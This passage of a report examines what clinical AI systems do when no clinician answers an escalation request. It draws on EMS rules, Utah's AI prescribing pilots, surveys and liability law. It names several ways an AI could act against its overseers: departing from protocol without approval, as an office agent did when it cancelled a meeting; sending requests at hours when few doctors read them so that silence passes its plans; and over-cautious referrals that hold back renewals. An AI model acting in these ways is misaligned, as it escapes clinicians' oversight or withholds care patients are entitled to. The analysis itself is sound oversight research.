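A request can become impossible to grant while the system waits. At the holding rate, the patient will have had 1.4 litres by minute 137, so a doctor who opens the request then can no longer limit the total to 1.2 litres. The doctor should instead see a question about stopping at 1.4 litres.

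The system should withdraw the request if it is no longer needed, for example because a doctor on a ward round has already changed the infusion, then tell everyone who received it and record the reason. But Liu and Liu would not let an agent be the only judge of whether a safety-critical task is finished, and they say that an improved reading alone should not restore the agent's permissions. If the sepsis patient's blood pressure recovers after the system has lost some of its authority, the system can report the recovery, but a clinician still has to restore that authority.

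## What should happen if no answer arrives?

The system needs a fallback for when nobody in the escalation chain answers in time. For example, the ward doctor may be in theatre and the consultant's phone may be off. The system can then keep to the protocol, make the proposed departure without approval, take a limited step that a clinician approved in advance, or hand the patient to an emergency team.

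Suppose the patient with sepsis and heart failure has been receiving fluid at the holding rate of 600 mL an hour, and no answer has come by minute 117. By then the patient has had 1.2 litres.

| Fallback | What happens to the sepsis patient |
| --- | --- |
| Keep to the protocol | The system speeds up the infusion to reach 2.4 litres by the end of the third hour |
| Depart | It stops the infusion at 1.2 litres |
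| Limited step approved in advance | It continues at 600 mL an hour under a standing order, reaching about 1.8 litres |
| Emergency pathway | It calls a team to the bedside and keeps to the holding rate until they arrive |

### Keeping to the protocol

Falling back on the protocol's treatment doesn't rely on the system's judgement about an unusual patient, because specialists and a hospital committee have already reviewed that treatment. It also prevents a software fault from turning into an unauthorised departure. Since silence never counts as approval, the system has no incentive to avoid getting an answer.

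Following the protocol when no answer arrives is unsafe if the next step is itself dangerous, such as giving an antibiotic to which the patient is severely allergic. A nurse would refuse to give the drug. But withholding it also departs from the protocol, so a system with a strict rule against departures has no safe option. A hospital that chooses this fallback should at least give the system a standing order to withhold a drug in such cases and call someone.

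### Departing without permission

The closest precedent for departing without permission comes from American trials of experimental medical devices. Under federal rules, a doctor running such a trial normally needs the sponsor's agreement before departing from the trial plan. If the change could affect participants' safety, the doctor also needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration and an ethics board. In an emergency, the doctor may depart from the plan without prior agreement or approval to protect a participant's life or physical well-being. The doctor must then notify the sponsor and the ethics board as soon as possible, and within five working days.

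Nobody has to foresee the treatment or describe it beforehand. The justification is that a rule written to protect patients shouldn't force a clinician to stand by while a patient comes to serious harm.

However, the exception only lets the doctor use clinical authority they already have. The doctor is licensed to treat the patient, and the trial plan only restricts what the doctor would otherwise be free to do. A clinical system has no such licence, so only the protocol entitles it to treat anyone.

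Departing also works badly when the system is confident but wrong. A doctor might have noticed, for example, that the heart scan belonged to someone else. In the Electric Elves project, an office assistant that acted alone after five minutes of silence wrongly cancelled a research meeting. A similar mistake in a hospital could permanently damage a patient's organs. Software also repeats its mistakes, so if fifty hospitals used the same system and each had one such patient a week, it could make about fifty bad departures before the first five-day report was due.

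### When an ambulance crew can't reach the hospital

When paramedics in California need to go beyond their standing orders, they ask a base hospital, which directs them by radio or telephone. The California Code of Regulations' *Medical Control* section requires each local medical director to set written criteria for treatment when communication fails, and to have someone review the paramedics' actions afterwards. It leaves the details to the director, and counties have adopted opposite rules.

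San Diego County Emergency Medical Services Office's *Communications Failure* (2025) covers weak signals, broken equipment, a "system busy" tone and unintelligible speech. If a crew can't make or keep contact and reasonably decides that delay may endanger the patient, it may give treatments that normally need a base hospital order. It must keep trying to make contact, report by voice as soon as it succeeds, and send the county a form within 24 hours. During routine busy periods, crews may declare a failure only after making reasonable attempts to reach more than one base hospital.

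Yolo County EMS Agency's *Communication Failure* (2018) takes the opposite position. Treatments marked as needing a physician's order or contact "shall not be performed/administered", though crews may start the other procedures in the county's protocols. The policy is probably still in force. The agency's *Table of Contents* (2024) lists it, and the agency's *June 2025 EMS Protocol Updates* (2025) doesn't mention a change, although that memo mainly covers treatment protocols.

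The June 2025 memo also shows how a county can widen paramedics' authority without changing its rule on lost contact. The agency added a standing order for tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for women who bleed heavily after childbirth. It also added the drug as a mist for uncontrolled nosebleeds, but only on a base hospital order. If the radio fails, a crew can still give the drug for bleeding after childbirth but presumably can't use the mist for a nosebleed.

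Three other county EMS agencies agree with San Diego: Monterey County EMS in *Base Hospital Communication Failure* (2024), Imperial County EMS Agency in *Base Hospital Contact* (2025), and San Mateo County EMS Agency in *Base Hospital Communications* (2026).

| County and date | May the crew give treatments that need an order? | Report afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yolo, September 2018 | No | By voice, once the crew makes contact |
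| Monterey, July 2024 | Yes, if delay may jeopardise the patient's outcome | Crew within 24 hours, and the base hospital separately |
| San Diego, July 2025 | Yes, for base hospital orders, if delay may jeopardise the patient | Form within 24 hours |
| Imperial, July 2025 | Yes, including those needing a physician's approval, if the patient's condition warrants it | Form within 24 hours, and a medical director's findings within seven days |
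| San Mateo, July 2026 | Yes, if delay may jeopardise the patient | Written explanation within 24 hours, and the paramedic must be ready to justify the decision |

Even the counties that let crews give some care without an order when contact fails keep them within approved protocols. In San Mateo, the base hospital can order care that no protocol describes, but when contact fails, San Mateo County EMS Agency waives the order requirement only for care already in a protocol. Imperial County EMS Agency likewise requires treatment to stay within the paramedic's scope of practice and not deviate from protocols.

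The county has authorised these treatments in advance, only for when the crew can't contact the hospital, so they are not departures from guidelines. This supports letting a clinical system take limited steps that a clinician has approved beforehand, but not letting it carry out its own plan because nobody replied.

### Why nobody answers the radio

Silence may more often come from a busy base hospital than from a dead radio. Several commenters in San Diego County's *Draft Policy Public Comments Received* (2024) wrote that crews mostly use the policy when base hospitals are too busy to take their calls. One of them, Christopher Kahn, wrote that a nurse may be handling three radio channels and at least one telephone line, and that the telephone takes priority. While the nurse is on the telephone, a crew on the radio may be reporting to nobody. The crew then has to repeat much of its report,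 which ties up the channel and causes more failures.

John McCormack, another commenter, wanted crews to make very brief reports, or none, about patients with minor problems. Raising the threshold for a request applies the same remedy. If a hospital's system often gets no answer, the hospital should check whether the system's low-value requests are the reason.

The draft also required crews to try five ways of getting through. Kahn objected that a paramedic would have to stop caring for the patient to try them all, and the final policy lets crews use any of the five. Software can retry without neglecting a patient, but each extra call still interrupts someone.

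Kahn also complained that the draft did not release treatments that need an order from a base hospital *physician*. Under the protocols of the time, a crew without contact couldn't give a synchronised electric shock to a child with an unstable, abnormally fast heart rhythm, or any pain relief to a patient with an isolated head injury. It usually couldn't pronounce death either, so crews would have to take patients who were clearly dead to hospital while continuing CPR. Like the draft, the final policy releases only standing orders and base hospital orders, though the county may since have changed which treatments need a physician's order.

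There appear to be no published data on how patients fared under any of these rules, and no published audits of whether crews used them well. The reports counties collect would also be lopsided, because they mainly record treatments crews gave without contact. Yolo County EMS Agency asks for no special written report when a crew withholds a treatment, so any harm from its stricter rule would be hard to find. Even in San Diego, one commenter expected overworked crews to fill out the form poorly.

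### A limited step approved in advance

The system can take a step without an answer if a clinician approved it beforehand. Early approval also gives the clinician time to consult colleagues, read the evidence and set limits.

A hospital could copy the structure of the California rules. Its protocol would list the departures that need an order and state which of them the system may make without one if it has tried to reach at least two people and delay would endanger the patient. For the sepsis patient, the rule might allow 600 mL of fluid an hour until the end of the third hour, provided a scan has confirmed severe heart failure and blood pressure stays above a stated level.

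The patient would end up with about 1.8 litres, which neither plan called for. A compromise may be sensible with fluid, but with other treatments it can be worse than either choice. Half a dose of an antibiotic, for example, might fail to control an infection and still cause an allergic reaction.

Advance approval also doesn't help in situations that nobody foresaw. A permission broad enough to cover them, such as "reduce treatment if the patient seems unlikely to tolerate it", would leave the decision to the system.

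### Handing the patient to an emergency team

Designers of automated cars face a similar problem when a driver doesn't respond. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. When the driver needs to take over, the system issues a warning and keeps driving. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts a minimal-risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the warning began. It slows down with its hazard lights on and stops unless the driver takes control.

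The regulation also requires the car to warn the driver of foreseeable events, such as the end of the motorway, early enough that it can stop before getting there even if the driver never responds. A clinical system must likewise leave time for its fallback. Suppose an emergency team takes 15 minutes to reach the sepsis patient and 15 to decide, and a nurse needs 10 minutes to set a new total. To limit the total to 1.2 litres by minute 117, the system has to call the team by minute 77, rather than wait until minute 117 to conclude that nobody will answer.

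If a driver doesn't respond, the car can stop, which is usually safer than driving on with nobody in charge, though not on a motorway. Treatment for a patient in shock has no equivalent of stopping. Medical devices have fallback modes for faults, but a preset infusion rate can still be wrong for the patient.

The nearest equivalent is to get a qualified person to the bedside. This is the only one of the four fallbacks that replaces the missing clinician, and nobody has to decide beforehand whether the system or the protocol is right.

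Calling the team about an unanswered request is a poor choice when the request isn't urgent, such as a dose change for ordinary hypertension. It can also fail when the hospital is overloaded, because the team may include the same doctors who didn't answer. If a system sent 16 requests an hour and 5% went unanswered, it would call the team about 19 times a day, and requests would soon be waiting for the team as well.

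For patients at home, the emergency pathway has to include the patient. *Considering patient safety in autonomous e-mental health systems* (Tielman, Neerincx and colleagues, 2019) proposes a procedure for software that delivers mental health care and detects a risk such as suicide. The patient must agree beforehand to let the software contact a carer. If a carer can step in at once, the software tells the patient and hands over to the carer.

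If the patient is in crisis and no carer can step in, the software alerts the carer and tells the patient when to expect contact, so the patient doesn't feel forgotten. It also gives the patient a way to reach the carer directly, in case the network fails, and suggests ways to reduce the risk in the meantime. In one system for depression, these suggestions range from taking a bath to ringing a 24-hour suicide line. If the patient is not in crisis, the software asks the patient to contact the carer and also sends the carer a message. The carer gets in touch only if the patient hasn't done so within a set time.

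Tielman and colleagues based the procedure on interviews with eight experts and on earlier safety protocols. Their experiment tested how to persuade people to seek help and did not test the handover, so nobody knows how well the handover works. A hospital could still borrow the idea of telling the patient when no doctor has replied. A patient who is awake, or a relative at the bedside, could then press the call button or find a nurse.

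### Three designs for clinical AI

*Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes three routes for a system that manages long-term conditions such as hypertension and diabetes.

| Route | Examples | If the clinician is silent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous execution | Booking a follow-up visit, sending a refill reminder | No clinician is involved |
| Clinician review with default | A standard, guideline-supported increase in medication | The recommended action goes ahead after a set window |
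| Clinician decision required | A new drug, an unusual patient, a conflict with the patient's wishes | Nothing happens until a clinician decides |

In the middle route, the system treats silence as approval, but the example given is treatment that the guideline already supports. Most departures would probably belong in the last route, where the system waits for an answer. Proceeding without an answer is also easier to defend in this setting, because a week's delay in adjusting blood pressure tablets does little harm, so the system could wait long enough for a part-time doctor to see the request. Proceeding by default would also counter doctors' well-documented tendency to leave treatment unchanged when it isn't working.

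The boundaries between the routes are meant to shift as the system builds a track record. Singh and colleagues expect more decisions to move from the last route to the middle one and then to full autonomy. If a hospital counted every unanswered recommendation as a success, the system would gain autonomy from decisions that nobody had checked. The record should therefore include only decisions that a clinician reviewed or whose results someone checked. Singh and colleagues simulated how the system learns, but not how clinicians respond to these routes, and they do not specify how long the window should be.

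*DxDirector* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that works through a diagnosis, asks physicians for the examinations and tests it can't perform, and is built to wait for their answers. A separate AI supervisor compares each step with a list of high-risk situations. The list includes shock, stroke and sepsis with organ failure, as well as any proposed step that would exceed the model's scope or conflict with local policy.

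When the supervisor finds a match, DxDirector stops planning and ordering tests. It produces a short card with the patient's complaint, the recent facts and the rule that was triggered. It then hands the case to a physician and does nothing more until that physician explicitly acknowledges it. The published description gives no time limit for the acknowledgement and no second physician to contact if none arrives.

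Halting works if a physician is already nearby, which is likely while DxDirector depends on physicians to examine the patient. It also can't interrupt treatment, because DxDirector isn't giving any, but a system running an infusion couldn't simply do the same. Delay does harm fastest in many of the conditions that make DxDirector halt, so if no one answers the card, the sickest patients could get the least help.

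The tests show that the supervisor can recognise when to call for a physician, but they don't show what happens to the patient if no physician comes. In 500 cases that the researchers had altered to include dangers, the supervisor caught 98.6% of the high-risk ones, and 92.5% of its alarms were correct. It also flagged all ten real emergency patients in a small trial.

*A Multidisciplinary Model for Risk Management and Detection of Ageist Bias* (Cohen, Adler and Nissanholtz-Gannot, 2026) addresses software that gives older patients low priority because of their age. Normally, a team of specialists would review a suspect recommendation before a clinician approved it. The proposal allows for reviewers sometimes being too slow. When intensive care is full, queues are long or decisions are taking too long, a "high-load safety mode" would act without waiting for the team.

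The mode applies a fixed rule. If age accounts for more than a set share of the factors behind a recommendation, the software replaces the recommendation with a cautious one based on other measurements. The attending doctor can confirm or override the replacement, and the team reviews the case later. The mode may not start irreversible treatment or deny anyone care.

This design requires a doctor, though not a committee. Its limits would still be useful in a fallback for a system acting alone, particularly the ban on denying care, because withholding treatment can be as serious as giving it. For the sepsis patient, stopping at 1.2 litres might count as denying care, even though the pump would be doing less.

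Cohen and colleagues illustrate the mode with a thought experiment, which they don't present as evidence. In it, the software suppresses a "low priority" label for a 79-year-old with severe breathing failure, the doctor admits the patient to intensive care, and the patient recovers. Cohen and colleagues also warn that the mode could suppress valid recommendations and that tired clinicians might rely on it too much. Even with a cautious recommendation, someone would still have to choose between patients if the intensive care unit were full.

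### Why silence is weak evidence of approval

Some designs let a system act unless a clinician objects in time. This is level 6 on Sheridan's scale of automation, and Utah's draft law would not count it as meaningful review. Silence doesn't show whether a doctor read the request and agreed or never saw it.

How much silence reveals depends on how many requests doctors read. Let q be the share of requests that a doctor would refuse after reading them, and r the share that a doctor reads in time. Assume that a doctor who disagrees always objects and one who agrees says nothing. The only requests that don't go ahead are those a doctor reads and refuses, which make up qr of the total. The ones that go ahead but shouldn't are those that a doctor would have refused but never read, or q(1 − r). Therefore

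share of actions that a doctor would have refused = q(1 − r) / (1 − qr)

If doctors would refuse 20% of requests, the results are:

| Requests read in time | Requests that go ahead | Of those, share a doctor would have refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 82% | 2% |
| 50% | 90% | 11% |
| 30% | 94% | 15% |
| None | 100% | 20% |

If doctors are expected to reply only when they object, silence is reasonable evidence of agreement on a well-staffed day, but it is no evidence when nobody reads the requests. The actions that go ahead then are no better than the system's unreviewed plans. If doctors are expected to tap "yes" when they agree, silence is almost no evidence of their opinion, regardless of staffing.

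The middle column also shows a bad incentive, since the system's plans go ahead more often when fewer doctors are reading. A developer who judged the system by how many of its plans went ahead, or trained it to increase that number, would reward it for sending requests at 3 a.m., even if nobody intended this.

Developers already train clinical models to rely less on doctors. In the last stage of DxDirector's training, a correct diagnosis earned 10 points divided by the number of times the model had requested a physician's help, so it earned 10 points after one request and 2 after five. Those requests were for tests and examinations, not permission, and a separate supervisor decides when to escalate. A similar reward would be much more dangerous in a system that could treat an unanswered request as approval.

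A hospital could reduce the problem by starting the objection period only when a doctor opens the request. If nobody opens it, the system would use another fallback. Some opened requests would still go undecided, so the hospital could also compare how often plans go ahead at different hours. If the rate rises whenever staffing falls, the most likely explanation is that fewer people are checking.

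### When there are too few clinicians

One objection to a rule that nothing happens without an answer is that inaction also harms patients, especially those with the fewest doctors. The rule may work in a teaching hospital but leave patients in a rural clinic untreated until Monday. The problem can also arise during the day. Singh and colleagues cite economic modelling that assumed only 25% of recommendations lead to action in services run through insurers, and 50% in those built into a clinic. They consider these figures realistic.

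Consider two hospitals whose systems each send 200 requests a year. Doctors would approve 40% of the requests at both. The well-staffed hospital answers 95% of them in time, and the short-staffed one answers 60%. (These figures are invented.)

| Each year | Well-staffed hospital | Short-staffed hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests with no answer in time | 10 | 80 |
| Good departures lost if silence means no | 4 | 32 |
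| Bad departures made if silence means yes | 6 | 48 |

A departure is good here if a doctor would have approved the request, and bad if a doctor would have refused it. Under the cautious rule, the short-staffed hospital misses eight times as many good departures as the other hospital, so the objection is right about who bears the harm. But the short-staffed hospital would also make eight times as many bad departures under the permissive rule. At both hospitals, departing without an answer is better on average only if the benefit to a patient from a good departure is more than one and a half times the harm from a bad one.

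A shortage of doctors makes the choice of fallback more important, but it can strengthen the case for either option. Continuing the wrong treatment does more harm if no doctor will come for two days, and so does a bad departure from guidelines if nobody is there to notice and correct it.

The shortage does strengthen the case for approving limited steps in advance, because a doctor makes each decision once instead of every night. If such approvals covered half the good departures that go unanswered, the short-staffed hospital would recover 16 a year and the well-staffed one only two. Several small hospitals might be able to share the work of writing these approvals, although each would need to check that its own staff could monitor the patients safely.

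Hospitals could replace the invented figures with real ones by recording every unanswered request. Imperial County EMS Agency already requires a medical director to review each reported communication failure and submit findings within seven days. A hospital could do the same and ask the reviewing doctor what they would have decided, using only the information available at the time and without seeing how the patient fared. The review should include cases where the system kept to the protocol, because reviewing only those where it acted without permission would reveal almost nothing about the harm from waiting.

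## What do current rules and pilots let a system do before a clinician answers?

Utah's regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product for a limited time while the state agrees not to enforce certain rules against it. Two of the pilots cover repeat prescriptions and acne treatment. In both, a doctor approves every prescription at first, and the plan is for the software to later prescribe without waiting for a doctor.

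### Review before release, then afterwards

Doctronic's software renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. It can't start a new drug or change a dose. Under Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the patient first proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle. The software checks a prescription database for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illness.

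The system refers the case to a physician if the case is too complex, if information conflicts (such as a newer prescription with a different dose), or if the patient's condition suggests a complication from the drug. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

Nolla Health's pilot goes further because its software issues first prescriptions. The company announced the pilot, which has a three-stage rollout, on 5 October 2026 (Lund, *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, 2026). Doctors must review every case at the start (KLIF, *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?*, 2026). The software can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), which also gives the thresholds for the later stages.

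| Stage | Doctronic, under its agreement | Nolla Health | If the reviewer never looks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review before release | First 250 patients | First 100 patients | The patient gets no prescription |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient | The prescription has already gone out |
| Review of a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | A weekly sample | The prescription has already gone out |

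A clean record at the end of the first stage would be fairly weak evidence of safety. If doctors found no serious mistakes in Nolla's first 100 cases, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 3%. If they found none in 250 cases, it could be as high as about 1.2%. Later reviews would lower this upper limit, but they would take place after patients already had the drugs.

### Why Doctronic is still in its first phase

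Tanner (2026) reports in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that a licensed practitioner still authorised every Doctronic request in early November 2026. Accounts differ on what the company must do to end this phase. The agreement requires review before release for 250 patients in total. Medical Economics (2026) describes 250 decisions in each drug class, after which the software may act alone in that class. Deseret News (2026) reports that the company must complete at least 250 refills in each of the nine classes before the phase ends, a total of at least 2,250.

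The numbers so far are well short of that. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises data that Doctronic gave the state. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the data, and the radio station KUER published it in October. Patients made 2,317 requests between January and September 2026, and the AI completed fewer than 600. At that pace, it wouldn't complete 2,250 before October 2027, the latest the agreement could end with its one possible extension.

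These figures don't show that doctors handled the other 1,700 or so requests. Some patients may have failed the identity check or given up partway through the questions. When the software can't identify a patient or read the prescription, the agreement requires it to give the patient an email address for technical support, so some failures never reach a clinician.

The share of cases to be reviewed in the second phase is also unclear. The agreement requires physicians to review all of them, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10%.

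### Which renewals the software refers

Fierce Healthcare also gives results for the first five months, as judged by Doctronic's own physicians. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and at least one of up to two reviewing physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of them. It did not approve the other 28%, and the physicians called 31% of its escalations overly cautious. If those rates apply throughout, every 100 requests produce about nine needless referrals and two renewals that neither physician thought appropriate. (The 72% is far higher than the quarter of requests in the KUER data, perhaps because it counts only requests that reached a clinical decision.)

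Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Zach Boyd, who heads the state's AI office, has also called the software overly cautious, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Approving more would save doctors' time by reducing needless referrals, but it could also increase the number of bad renewals. Once renewals are no longer reviewed before release, the bad ones will go straight to the pharmacy. According to Nonalgorithmic, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI on 13 renewals with safety concerns. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking the company's results for the state.

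Tuning can't make up for information the software doesn't have. Nonalgorithmic quotes a warning by Jaiswal and colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine*: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." They found nothing in the public materials showing that the software can access a patient's laboratory results or physician notes.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring access to the patient's health record, but its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) recommends only encouraging it. The memo argues that pharmacists and covering doctors also often renew prescriptions with little information, and that the list of eligible drugs excludes those that need routine laboratory monitoring. The second argument is hard to reconcile with the memo's own proposals, which would require current laboratory values for patients on three drugs that prevent clots and a blood test for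 those on the diuretic chlorthalidone.

Those proposals would also limit how long the software could keep renewing a prescription without clinician review, even if it detected no problem. For the three clot-preventing drugs, the first renewal would last 30 days, a physician would have to see the patient at about day 90, and a physician would review the case twice a year after that. Any sign of bleeding would send the case to a physician at once. Patients taking long-term prednisone, a steroid, would need a visit at day 60 and then every quarter.

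### How long referred patients wait

There appear to be no published waiting times for patients whom Doctronic's software refers to a clinician, although the company's web page, *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, advertises that most renewals take a few minutes and that physicians are available at any hour. Medical Economics reports that patients the AI doesn't clear can have a free video visit.

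The agreement requires "immediate physician attention" for urgent cases, but it doesn't define "immediate" or name a second physician for cases that the first one misses. It does include a measure of time from request to pharmacy, but only as a benchmark for the third phase. By then most renewals won't involve a doctor, so a median would reveal little about the patients who have to wait for one. (The May memo lists refill timeliness among the outcomes the pilot is tracking, so the state may have earlier figures.)

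If no physician answers, the patient gets no new tablets, so how long the patient can wait depends mainly on how many are left. Someone with ten days' supply can wait overnight, but someone who has just taken their last apixaban tablet can't wait long, because stopping that drug suddenly raises the risk of a clot.

Utah already lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The drug must not be a controlled substance, the patient must currently be taking it, and the pharmacy must have it on file. The refill can cover 30 days or match the quantity last dispensed. Most American states allow something similar when the pharmacist has tried in good faith to reach the prescriber and failed.

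A licensed professional decides whether to take a limited step that the law authorised in advance, as in the California rules for lost radio contact. A renewal service could direct patients to a pharmacist when its own doctors don't answer in time.

### Utah's draft law

On 24 November 2026, Utah's AI office, working with a state representative, posted draft legislation for the 2027 session. The draft has no bill number, and the office says it may change. Its main definitions, as quoted in Nonalgorithmic's summary, classify a system by what it does before a clinician decides.

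| Class | What the system may do before a clinician reviews it | Where it may operate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assistive | Draft notes or suggest a diagnosis, but take no clinical action until a licensed provider decides | No sandbox agreement needed |
| Directive | Carry out a clinical action under an approved written protocol | Only under a sandbox agreement |
| Integrated autonomous | Diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review | Only under a sandbox agreement |

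Under the draft, a review counts as meaningful only if a licensed clinician judges what the system has produced for that particular patient, does so before the patient receives it, and has the authority to change or reject it. The draft rules out review after the fact, approval by silence, spot checks, checks that only confirm that the software ran or that someone filled in a form, and review by a clinician too overloaded, rushed or poorly informed to judge the output.

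Only the first stage of the Doctronic and Nolla pilots could pass this test, and only if the doctors had enough time for a proper review. The later stages could still go ahead under sandbox agreements. The draft would therefore let systems act without an answer only in the sandbox, where the state audits them regularly.

A system treating the patient with sepsis and heart failure could fall into any of the three classes. Running the standard infusion under the hospital's approved protocol looks like directive use, so even ordinary treatment might require a sandbox agreement. Asking to halve the fluid, and waiting for a doctor's decision before changing it, looks assistive. If the system stopped the fluid at 1.2 litres because nobody had replied, it would be treating the patient without meaningful review.

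The rule against rushed reviews could make a very short response window unlawful outside the sandbox. If a hospital gave its night doctor 30 seconds to settle each request, a court might decide that no meaningful review had taken place. But the rule doesn't limit how long the patient may wait, and Nonalgorithmic's summary mentions no such limit and no procedure for unanswered requests. According to the summary, hospitals must record, for every AI tool, when a clinician must review or overrule its output and who learns of its failures. Each hospital could choose its own response window and include it in that record.

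### Other definitions of oversight

The *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill for state legislators from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), sets a looser test. It would let "supervised autonomous AI" carry out a diagnosis or treatment under a licensed provider "who retains intervening ability". A doctor who could have stepped in but didn't would seem to satisfy this definition, though this would not count as review under Utah's draft.

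The American Medical Association (AMA), the main national association of doctors, published a governance framework for agentic AI in October 2026. According to Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, the framework's principle is that AI must earn clinical authority through evidence. This principle bears on when a pilot should move from one stage to the next, but it doesn't by itself determine how long a system should wait for an answer.

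Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The person overseeing the system must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to stop it in a safe state. The article sets no time limit for a response. A system treating a patient in shock may have no safe state in which to stop. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these requirements to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this by up to a year.

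### What prescribers would accept

LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, asked 136 American clinicians who can prescribe, three-quarters of them physicians, whether AI should issue prescriptions without a clinician signing off on each one. For low-risk refills, 23.5% supported this for patients without complex medical problems and 14% for patients with them. Support was 5% or less for high-risk refills and for all new prescriptions, for both groups of patients. On this evidence, a minority of prescribers support Doctronic's later phases and almost none support Nolla's.

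The sample came mostly from one university-affiliated hospital system, and people with strong objections may have been more likely to respond. The exact percentages might not hold elsewhere, but more than 83% of respondents opposed new prescriptions, so most people in a somewhat different sample probably would too.

Two-thirds of the respondents (67.4%) would not permit AI prescribing unless the system stopped and called a clinician when its confidence was low. Respondents also compared systems that escalated with one that never did, on a five-point scale. The average rating was 3.71 for a system with well-calibrated confidence scores and 2.06 for one with badly calibrated scores. They evidently thought an unreliable trigger for escalation was worse than none, perhaps because people would trust it.

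Only 5.3% wanted AI companies to be mainly responsible for setting the confidence threshold, while 59.5% chose a regulator, an independent clinical board or a body representing several groups. Many of them would presumably be uneasy about a company tuning its own software to refer fewer cases, as Oskowitz described.

Respondents wanted different information in a request depending on why the system was uncertain. When the medical evidence supported several treatments, 71.0% wanted to see the competing options. When the system had data on too few similar patients, only 36.9% wanted the options, and 46.9% preferred the clinical data with no recommendation. The sepsis request would arguably involve both kinds of uncertainty, because the studies conflict and few of them describe patients with such severe heart failure.

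LaRocco and colleagues then described four cases in which an AI issued a new prescription and the patient had a serious reaction. In two, the AI had referred the case to a clinician, who agreed with it. In all four, respondents held organisations (the developer, the regulator and the health system) more responsible on average than the clinician and patient. The gap was smallest when the AI had reported low confidence and the clinician had approved the prescription anyway.

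None of the four cases involved a clinician who answered late or didn't answer, so the survey can't show whom prescribers would blame when no answer came. LaRocco and colleagues also didn't test whether clinicians would accept responsibility if they had less time with a case than they wanted, as night doctors usually do when answering urgent requests.

### Who is answerable for delay and silence

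Michelle Mello, a health law scholar quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, says courts haven't worked out who is liable when prescribing software causes harm, mostly because nobody has asked them to. Slides on a State of Utah website also list supervision, liability and any standard of care for AI as unsettled.

Utah's authority to run the Doctronic pilot is in dispute. The state and the company maintain that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Bressman (2026) argues in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* that the software is a medical device under FDA guidance, which would bring it under federal regulation. FDA had not commented publicly when Bressman wrote in April.

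Under the agreement, Utah's licensing division will not take action against Doctronic for renewals that follow the agreement's terms. Nor will it take action against a physician merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal, provided the physician had no direct contact with the patient. But patients keep their right to sue, so a doctor or company protected from action by the division could still lose a malpractice case.

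Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for malpractice and for harm from delayed care, and cap each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever is greater, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. In May the office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for claims about renewals. None of its specific changes addresses the clause on delayed care, which is the one most likely to matter to a patient whose referral went unanswered.

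Ordinary negligence law gives some guidance on late answers. A patient generally has to show that someone owed them a duty of care, fell below the accepted standard and so caused them harm. If the sepsis patient's doctor answered an hour late but would have refused the request anyway, the delay did not change the treatment. If the doctor would have approved it, the patient's lawyers would ask why the answer took so long and whether the hospital had sent the request to someone who could reasonably have replied. The system's log of when each person received and opened the request would be important evidence for either side.

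A jury may judge a doctor more harshly for missing an AI's request than for making an error with no AI involved. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who had overlooked bleeding in a patient's brain. The patient had the support of 56.3% of participants when the case involved no AI, and of 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleeding. The figure fell to 48.8% when participants also learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. A doctor who overlooked a valid request might therefore be able to cite the number of needless ones in their defence. The comparison is loose because the radiologist had looked at the scan, while a doctor in theatre may never have seen the message.

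When a system acts because no clinician has answered, no clinician has made the decision. Utah's draft would treat whoever controls a system that acts before review as a health care provider, open to a malpractice claim. Controllers could include the developer and anyone else who is entitled, or in practice able, to put the system into use, configure it, steer it, limit it or switch it off. The patient could recover the full amount from any one of them, and no sandbox agreement could waive malpractice liability.

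A hospital that set a ten-minute response window and chose what the system would do if no one answered in time would struggle to argue that it had not configured the system. A lawyer might also argue that the doctor on call was a controller because the doctor could have stopped the action, though that would be harsh if the doctor never received the request.

The draft would be more lenient toward a clinician who acts on a wrong output, presuming that they met the standard of care unless something in the system could reasonably have revealed the error. As Nonalgorithmic describes it, this presumption doesn't cover a clinician who leaves a request unanswered. Under a different provision, neither using AI nor declining to use it is a breach in itself, but it is unclear whether ignoring a request counts as declining. If it doesn't, a busy doctor might be legally safer approving a plausible request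 than leaving it open, which would encourage the quick approvals that the draft's test of meaningful review is meant to exclude.
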